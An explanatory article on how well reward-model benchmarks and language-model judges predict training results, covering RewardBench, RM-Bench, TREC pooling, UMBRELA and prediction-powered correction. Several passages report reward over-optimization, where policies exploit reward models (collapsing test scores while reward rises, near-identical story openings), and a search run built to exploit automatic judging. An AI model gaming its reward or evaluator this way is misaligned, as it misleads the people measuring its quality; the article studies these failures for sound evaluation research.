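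Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, as Malik and colleagues summarise it, found that training also depends on the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's responses to one prompt. The exponential formula for the trained policy may explain why. With the penalty used in the PPO runs, β = 0.05, if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the formula multiplies its probability relative to the other by e², or about 7.4. If a second reward model with the same accuracy ranks the responses identically but scores them only 0.01 apart, the factor is 1.2, and the policy barely changes. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with the penalty lowered to 0.0325, and the policies still lagged. This rules out a small difference in spread as the cause, but not a tenfold one.

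They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself. The figures support this advice, since reward models built from the policy's own lineage with matching prompts gave the best results even when their benchmark scores were mediocre.

### Human votes on the trained policies

The nine tests in the PPO experiment measure skills such as mathematics and coding. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, instead measured how much people liked the trained models. They took nine popular reward models that did well on the first RewardBench and had each score 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They used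 DPO to train a copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs. They then put the nine copies and some models without this training on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

The untrained Llama model had a rating of 1178. Training with the best reward model raised this to 1216, but training with four of the nine left it between 1172 and 1176, which is no improvement given a margin of error of about ten. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Five of the nine also appear in RM-Bench's list of leading models. InternLM2-7B, which scored lowest of those five, produced the best policy. The highest scorer, a Skywork model, produced a policy no better than the untrained Llama model.

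The policies' later responses can't explain this failure, because training used only responses from the starting model. One likely reason is that the reward models are all good and score within a narrow range, so small errors in the benchmark can reverse their order. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to RewardBench. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from the developers of the Qwen models, warns that optimizing for one benchmark can lower scores on others, and that a higher benchmark score did not necessarily lead to a better trained model. With only nine reward models, a correlation must be above about 0.67 or below about -0.67 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

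Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to predict training results better. It has 16,038 human preferences between responses from 20 models, and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single model. Accuracy on the human preferences was the best predictor, and the benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena ratings. Scoring each reward model on its worst categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. But the researchers tried many measures on the same nine reward models, so the winner's curse probably inflates the best correlation.

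### RM-Bench and the difference between selection and training

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to make stored responses harder to judge by their style. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response to most prompts, and each response has a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. In the hardest comparisons, the wrong response has the more attractive style. The best reward model overall got 70.1 percent of all comparisons right but only 46.6 percent of the hardest ones, which is worse than guessing.

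Reward models with higher RM-Bench scores also did better at best-of-N on coding and mathematics, in line with the RewardBench 2 result. For PPO, Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench, but these figures come from only four reward models, and all four policies started from the same model. The reported p-values, 0.07 and 0.51, match 12 data points, the number expected from four reward models tested on three kinds of task. Results from the same reward model are not independent, so even the weak significance of the 0.55 correlation is probably overstated.

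Across these studies, accuracy on stored responses predicts the results of best-of-N better than the results of training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found, in a single experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct and the first RewardBench, that accuracy was generally more strongly related to results with best-of-N than with PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. One likely reason for the difference between best-of-N and PPO is coverage, which stays good in best-of-N when N is small but can become very poor in PPO. PPO also depends on the size of the differences between scores, while best-of-N depends only on which score is highest.

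### Designs that might predict training better

Some newer benchmarks also check why a reward model prefers a response. They can do this with *generative reward models*, language models that write out their reasoning before naming the better response. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared RRM-32B, which scored 88.5 percent on pairs from RewardBench 2, with Qwen3-14B, which scored 87.9 percent. They then used each to train the same policy. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its test scores collapsed while its reward kept rising.

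When RRM-32B picked the right response, its reasoning failed to match a reference explanation 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 20.1 percent for Qwen3-14B. In one example of this fault, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a reward model correctly picks the comforting reply, but only because the reply uses bullet points. Bullet points identify the better reply in this stored pair, but they won't once a policy learns to use them in every reply.

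Lai and colleagues therefore count a verdict as correct only if the reasoning is also sound. On RewardBench 2, this score had a correlation of 0.92 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.38 for plain accuracy. But the comparison covers only a handful of policies, and the one that collapsed strongly affects the result. For the six other policies whose scores they list, the correlations work out at 0.81 for the stricter score and 0.66 for plain accuracy. Checking the reasoning still looks useful, but its advantage is much smaller. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasoning matched them.

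*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. It predicted training results better than two earlier personalized benchmarks, but its ranking of reward models still correlated only weakly with their rankings after PPO (Spearman correlation 0.37) and best-of-N (0.26). Like tau, Spearman correlation runs from −1 to 1. The reported values appear to come from a comparison of six reward models, and with so few, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance.

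Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, come closest to comparing stored responses with a policy's own. They trained reward models of several sizes to judge pairs of human-written stories from Reddit. Some models reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave it directly. The models that reasoned were more accurate on the stored stories at every size. They then used both kinds to train policies, which repeatedly wrote new pairs of stories for the reward model to judge. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the reward model that answered directly produced the better policy at its peak. More training could also make a reward model worse at training policies. One version with 79.2 percent accuracy on stored stories trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 percent.

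This would be expected if the reasoning models' advantage didn't carry over from human stories to the policies' stories, but the experiment can't establish that. The two kinds of reward model were also trained differently, one by imitating correct verdicts and the other by reinforcement learning. In addition, the policies were scored by a learned judge that had been trained on human stories and gave its verdicts directly, so it may have favored the same kinds of stories as the reward models that answered directly. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare the policies' best outputs in two of the settings, it preferred those obtained with the direct reward models in only 42 of 80 cases. In one of these settings, 94 percent of the stories that the first judge had rated so highly began with the same line.

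## Judging new outputs as they appear, with people or models

A benchmark of stored responses can't contain what a policy will write after training, so the obvious remedy is to judge each new system's outputs as they appear. Human judging adds a cost for every new system. Using a model as the judge costs little, but the scores then include any errors the model makes in judging unfamiliar outputs.

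### Classifiers trained on old judgments

In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007) trained a classifier for each topic on the documents that assessors had judged, then used it to label unjudged documents. With this classifier, an early counterpart of a reward model, an evaluator can compute the usual measures from a mix of human and predicted labels.

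They tried two classifiers, described in *Selective Labeling and Incomplete Label Mitigation for Low-Cost Evaluation* (Hui and Berberich, 2015). One was a simple statistical model of the words in relevant and nonrelevant documents. The other, a *support vector machine*, found the boundary that best separated the two groups, using the million most common terms and giving more weight to the rarer ones. If the relevant documents on sick building syndrome often mention ventilation and asbestos, such a classifier can label an unjudged document as relevant because it mentions both, even if it contains none of the words in the topic's title.

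The predicted labels gave more accurate evaluations than bpref. The advantage was greatest when the judgments were plentiful but highly biased against some systems, as they are when a new kind of system is scored on a deep old pool. This makes sense, because the classifier reads the unjudged documents that bpref ignores. Soboroff, who worked on the 2007 study, recalls in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that the method did worse when it had to label everything down to rank 1,000 than near the top of the ranking, where the search system has already removed most of the irrelevant documents.

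Hui and Berberich retested the support vector machine on 213 runs from four years of TREC's web track. With 20 percent of the documents labelled, it usually reproduced the full ranking of systems with a tau above 0.9, while zero-filling usually did worst. But they chose the labelled documents from a pool of all the runs' results, so no run was left out of the pool as a new system would be.

Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) updated the idea in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*. For each topic, they trained a small add-on to a neural ranking model with 222 million parameters, so that the add-on learned one assessor's view of what was relevant. They compared these classifiers with OpenAI's GPT-4o, run with two prompts from earlier studies. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's ranking of systems and the ranking from all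 the human judgments, on passages from the 2020 Deep Learning Track.

| Source of the missing labels | nDCG, top 10 | nDCG, top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier, 256 human judgments | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Topic classifier, 64 human judgments | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o, first prompt, eight judged examples | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o, first prompt, no examples | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, second prompt, no examples | 0.10 | 0.74 |
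| Zero-filling | −0.28 | 0.52 |

Changing the prompt moved GPT-4o's correlation from 0.60 to 0.10, so saying only that a model judged the outputs doesn't describe an evaluation well. The comparison favours the classifiers somewhat, because their training documents were sampled from the same pool as the documents they had to label. In a more realistic test, the human judgments covered only the results of a few runs. With three or four runs and enough training data, the classifiers still reached about 0.95, but their advantage over zero-filling shrank as the number of runs grew.

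Each of these classifiers works on only one topic, whereas a reward model has to work on prompts it has never seen. A developer with a fixed benchmark of 50 prompts could copy the approach by collecting, say, 128 judged responses per prompt, or 6,400 in total. These experiments didn't test whether that would work for free text. The developer couldn't train a policy against the same classifiers, though. Gienapp and colleagues point out that using one inside a search system amounts to training on the test set.

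### A pool that grows with each new system

An evaluator can have a language model judge every new document directly instead of predicting labels from old judgments. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues tested this at the bank JPMorganChase in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026). The model first judges a pool made up of the top 100 documents from each current system. When another system arrives, the model judges only the documents that aren't in the pool yet, and the evaluator reuses the existing judgments for the rest.

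The study compared 11 systems on four datasets: BM25, five dense retrieval models, and five hybrids that each merged BM25's ranking with that of one dense model. GPT-4.1 graded each document 0, 1 or 2. The table compares the systems' ranking by nDCG over the top ten results, computed from GPT-4.1's grades, with their ranking from published human judgments. The last column comes from a separate test.

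| Dataset | Queries | Judgments reused | Spearman correlation with human ranking | Pairs of systems in the same order | Ranking errors with one family withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (finance) | 648 | 65% | 0.91 | 49 of 55 | 8 |
| TREC-COVID | 50 | 66% | 0.69 | 43 of 55 | 10 |
| Natural Questions | 500 | 66% | 0.95 | 50 of 55 | 0 |
| FinRAGBench-V (finance) | 536 | 67% | 0.91 | 49 of 55 | 1 |

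Judging every system separately would have taken 1,907,400 judgments, and pooling cut this to 650,421. The saving depends on how similar the systems are, and the hybrids probably added few documents that BM25 or a dense model hadn't already returned. If they added none, the reuse rate among the other six systems was only 36 to 40 percent. The reuse rate would be close to zero for policies that write free text.

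For the last column, Nelson and colleagues ran the strict leave-out-uniques test on families of systems instead of teams. Across the four datasets, old judgments reversed the order of 19 pairs of systems. The largest loss in nDCG was 0.055, on TREC-COVID. Each dataset allows 100 comparisons between a withheld system and one from another family, so about one in ten were reversed on TREC-COVID and none on Natural Questions.

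Judging the new documents removed all 19 errors, but it was bound to. The test's "correct" ranking came from GPT-4.1's judgments on the full pool, and putting back the deleted judgments restores exactly that ranking. The test is useful for measuring how much zero-filling distorts the comparison, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 judges unfamiliar documents well.

Nelson and colleagues explain that the rankings are also stable partly because of how the metrics are defined. A system's P@10 can't change when the pool grows, because its own documents already have labels and those labels stay fixed. Recall, average precision and nDCG can change, but within one query each changes by the same factor for every system, so the order stays the same.

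New judgments can still change which system has the higher mean recall. Suppose query 1 has two known relevant documents, of which system A finds both and B finds one. Query 2 has four, of which A finds one and B finds two. Mean recall is (1.00 + 0.25)/2, or 0.63, for A and 0.50 for B. A new system then adds to the pool six more relevant documents for query 1 that A and B both missed. Recall on that query falls to 0.25 for A and 0.125 for B. Mean recall is now 0.25 for A and 0.31 for B, so B scores higher even though neither system's ranking changed.

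Nelson and colleagues checked how often reversals happen by adding the 11 systems in 500 random orders per dataset. On FiQA, 54 percent of the orders produced a reversal, nearly always between two systems whose final scores differed by 0.000014. No pair more than 0.001 apart reversed on any dataset.

### How good the agreement with people was

Only the study's comparison with human rankings could have counted against the model judge. The model and human judgments put 87 percent of pairs in the same order. Nelson and colleagues report 97 percent "once bootstrap uncertainty" is considered. They resampled the queries 10,000 times and excused a disagreement if the human judgments reversed the pair in more than 5 percent of the samples. By their count, this excused 20 of 27 disagreements (their table of agreements implies 29). The rule is generous, because a judge that guessed at random on every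 uncertain pair would also have all its mistakes on those pairs excused.

On three of the datasets, people had marked only one to three relevant documents per query, so those human rankings have the same weakness as the MS MARCO labels. Agreement was lowest on TREC-COVID, which has far more thorough judgments. Gaps in the human judgments may explain some of the disagreement, because people probably never judged many of the dense models' results, as happened with the models that Thakur and colleagues tested. The study can't show how much of the disagreement comes from these gaps.

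When Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic, regraded the whole TREC-COVID pool, it disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 27 percent of the documents but produced a similar ranking of systems, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89. Two models can share a mistake, so this agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

GPT-4.1 was lenient on most of the datasets. On FiQA, its labels gave an average nDCG 51 percent higher than people's did. Nelson and colleagues call this bias approximately uniform across systems, but the increase ranged from 29 percent for one dense model to 74 percent for BM25. If two systems really scored 0.40 and 0.30, those increases would turn the scores into 0.516 and 0.522 and reverse the order. (A judge that added the same number of points to every system would also produce larger percentages for the weaker ones, so the range alone doesn't prove that the order is wrong.)

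On FinRAGBench-V, a dense model from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-4.1, had the largest increase, 76 percent. The other dense models gained 30 to 52 percent, so a judge's error can differ a lot from one system to the next. These figures don't show a general preference for OpenAI's products, though, because the same OpenAI model gained less than average on FiQA.

The bank then used the method to choose among 62 versions of a search system for financial news. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 made 766,350 judgments for about $800. People would have needed almost 6,400 hours at thirty seconds per judgment. The bank chose a version that used OpenAI's embedding model. Nelson and colleagues report no human check of the final ranking.

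### Judges that resemble the systems they judge

One dispute about this arose from a 2024 TREC track on *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search system finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. For the search part, a program called UMBRELA used a language model to grade the passages. The ranking of 75 runs based on these grades had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking from human assessors, and the researchers who analysed it concluded that such judgments could replace manual ones. Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*.

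They first looked at the best runs, since researchers who reuse a collection usually want to show that a new system beats the best old ones. Among the top 20, tau fell to 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order. The objection is right to focus on the best runs, but the low tau has to be interpreted carefully, because close systems are hard for anyone to rank and assessors had judged only 27 queries. Two groups of people might also have disagreed more about the top 20 than about all 75 runs.

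Clarke's team had also entered a run designed to exploit automatic judging. They pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best ones to produce the final ranking. The run placed fifth under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under human judgments. The team built it without using UMBRELA itself, only a similar model and another published prompt.

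Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every team, with no intent to cheat, used UMBRELA's grades to reorder its results as a last step. The reordering made the systems better by human judgment, so developers would have a legitimate reason to do it. But UMBRELA's grades could then no longer distinguish the systems.

| Runs compared | Tau with people, original runs | Tau with people, all runs reordered by UMBRELA |
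|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

Twelve of the reordered runs had an nDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. The figure for the top five is based on only ten pairs, but the inflated scores are hard to dismiss. This is the same over-optimization problem, with a search system instead of a policy.

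Soboroff's more basic objection is that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as retrieving relevant documents, so a model's labels are just another system's output. Using them as the answer key makes that model the best possible system by definition. Suppose a judge labels 90 of 100 documents correctly, and a new system labels 98 correctly, including all ten that the judge got wrong. The new system agrees with the judge on only 88 documents, so it scores 88, while a system that copies all the judge's labels, including the mistakes, scores 100.

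A 2001 experiment by Soboroff and two colleagues shows a related danger. They picked documents at random from TREC pools, called them relevant and scored the systems. The ranking still resembled the official one, except that the best systems looked like the worst. Aslam and a colleague later found the reason. In TREC-8, an average of 11 systems returned each relevant document and three returned each nonrelevant one, so the random labels mostly rewarded systems for returning what others returned. This hurt the best systems, which had succeeded by finding documents that the others missed.

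Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, provided the first direct evidence that language-model judges favour search systems built on language models. Their judges were also more lenient than people and had trouble detecting small but statistically significant differences between systems. But the study found no sign that the judges treated AI-written text differently, although earlier studies had reported such a bias.

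Disagreement among human judges also limits what a high score can show. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), two new people per topic rejudged passages from the 2019 Deep Learning Track. They often disagreed with the original assessors, but the system rankings produced by the old and new labels had a tau of 0.90. The researchers also treated the new judges as search systems and scored them on the old labels. The judges reached an nDCG of about 0.81, while the best language-model rankers already scored 0.78 to 0.80. Rankers based on commercial models, and systems trained to imitate them, often dropped under the new labels. Above 0.81, a higher score may only mean that a system has learned one assessor's opinions.

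Defenders of model judges have some good replies. The queries in the 2024 track were new, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Balog and colleagues report that staff at Microsoft's search engine Bing regularly compare the model's labels with those of trained assessors. A model used as a judge may also be too slow or expensive to run as a search system, though Soboroff expects better hardware and smaller models to change that.

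Soboroff does allow that a judge can be useful if it has information that the systems it judges lack, such as human judgments on the same topics. The classifiers of Gienapp and colleagues meet this condition. A reward model usually doesn't if its developers trained it on public preference data that other developers also used for their policies.

None of these replies removes the need for people. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), to which both Clarke and Dietz contributed, had already found a tau of 0.86 between model and human rankings, and discussed various ways to divide the work between people and models.

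### Correcting the judge with a random sample

*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes one way to divide the work, by calibrating a model's scores on a few human judgments, estimating the confidence of each verdict, and sending the doubtful ones to people. This saves effort on outputs the model judges well, but it can give wrong verdicts with high confidence on unfamiliar outputs, and those cases never reach a person.

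Random sampling avoids this. Prediction-powered inference, the doubly robust estimate with every weight set to 1, can then correct the judge's average score for a new policy. It adds the average difference between people's scores and the judge's on a random sample of that policy's responses.

Suppose a model judge accepts 78 percent of 5,000 responses from a new policy. People and the judge then both score another 200 responses. People accept 132 of them, or 66 percent, and the judge accepts 158, or 79 percent. The judge's rate is 13 percentage points higher, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 13, or 65 percent. This correction works on average even for a poor judge, because it measures the judge's error on the new policy's own outputs.

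How much the judge helps depends on how often it agrees with people. Let ŝ be the judge's score for a response and s a person's. If the judge alone scores N responses and both score n others, the estimated variance of the corrected score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(\hat s)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{var}(s-\hat s)}{n}$$

In the example, suppose the judge accepted 32 responses that people rejected and rejected six that people accepted. The 95 percent margin of error is then 0.059. The 200 human judgments alone would have given 0.066, so adding the 5,000 model judgments narrowed the margin about as much as 50 more human judgments would have. If the judge and people had disagreed on only ten responses, eight one way and two the other, the margin would be 0.033, which would otherwise take almost 800 human judgments. The margin grows when the judge's errors vary from one response to the next. Being too lenient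 by the same amount on every response does not widen it, because the correction removes a constant error completely.

The sample that people judge has to come from the new policy. Suppose a developer takes the correction from last year's judgments on the old policy, where the judge accepted only 2 percentage points too many responses. The new policy's score becomes 0.76 when it should be 0.65. If the old policy's true score was 0.70, the developer will replace it with a worse one. The margin of error won't reveal this error, because it describes the judge's mistakes on the old responses, which were few. Reweighting the old judgments could help in principle, but for long responses the weights are usually too extreme.

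If users will see the best of 16 responses, people should judge the winning responses, because the model judge makes larger errors on those. The prompts must also be a random sample of the prompts that matter. A sample that favours doubtful cases needs inverse-probability weights before anyone can use it in the formula.

Comparing two similar policies takes more work than scoring one. To estimate the difference between them to within 0.02, using a judge that disagrees with people on about 5 percent of responses, a developer needs roughly 960 human judgments on each policy. Without the judge, the developer would need about 4,300 on each. Even with the judge, every new policy needs new human judgments, and most leaderboards don't collect them.

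### Collecting new preferences as the policy changes

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average. Subtracting 0.13 from every response's score leaves the responses in the same order, so it doesn't help a policy learn which ones to prefer. For training, developers have to correct the reward model itself. They can do this by repeatedly collecting new preferences on the current policy's responses, retraining the reward model and training the policy further.

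Meta had people judge new outputs on a large scale while developing Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. Each week, annotators wrote prompts and chose between responses from two versions of the model. Meta retrained its reward models on the growing collection and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model. Meta explained that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on the newest policy's responses. The company collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. If we assume two minutes for each, that is about 47,000 hours of work.

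The chat model kept improving, but this doesn't show how much the fresh responses contributed, because the number of judgments also grew in every round. For the third version, Meta trained only on responses from the version before it, and the model got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines. In later rounds, Meta also used the best responses from all earlier versions. Judgments on the current policy are therefore best used alongside the old ones.

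Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the cycle in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using simulated preferences in place of human ones. Over-optimization generally decreased from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains also shrank. Restarting each round from the original policy was the safest choice, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization, even after new judgments had improved the reward model.

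Developers may not need fresh responses after every update. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared training on a fixed set of responses with training on responses renewed continuously or from time to time. Continuous and occasional renewal worked about equally well, and both did much better than the fixed set. If the same holds for human judgments, collecting them in batches, as Meta did, loses little. But these experiments used automatic checks and a reward model to judge responses, so they tested the value of new responses but not of new human judgments.

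That difference matters in long training runs. The near-identical openings in Raychev and colleagues' story experiment suggest that judging new outputs doesn't help much if the judge keeps making the same mistake.

People who judge only batches drawn from the current policy will see few of the good responses that training has made rare. They are more likely to see what the reward model has been rejecting if they compare the policy's responses with those of other models, or with more varied samples from the policy itself. Developers should also keep some of the judged pairs in each new batch out of training, so that before they replace the old reward model they can measure how far its accuracy has fallen since the last round.
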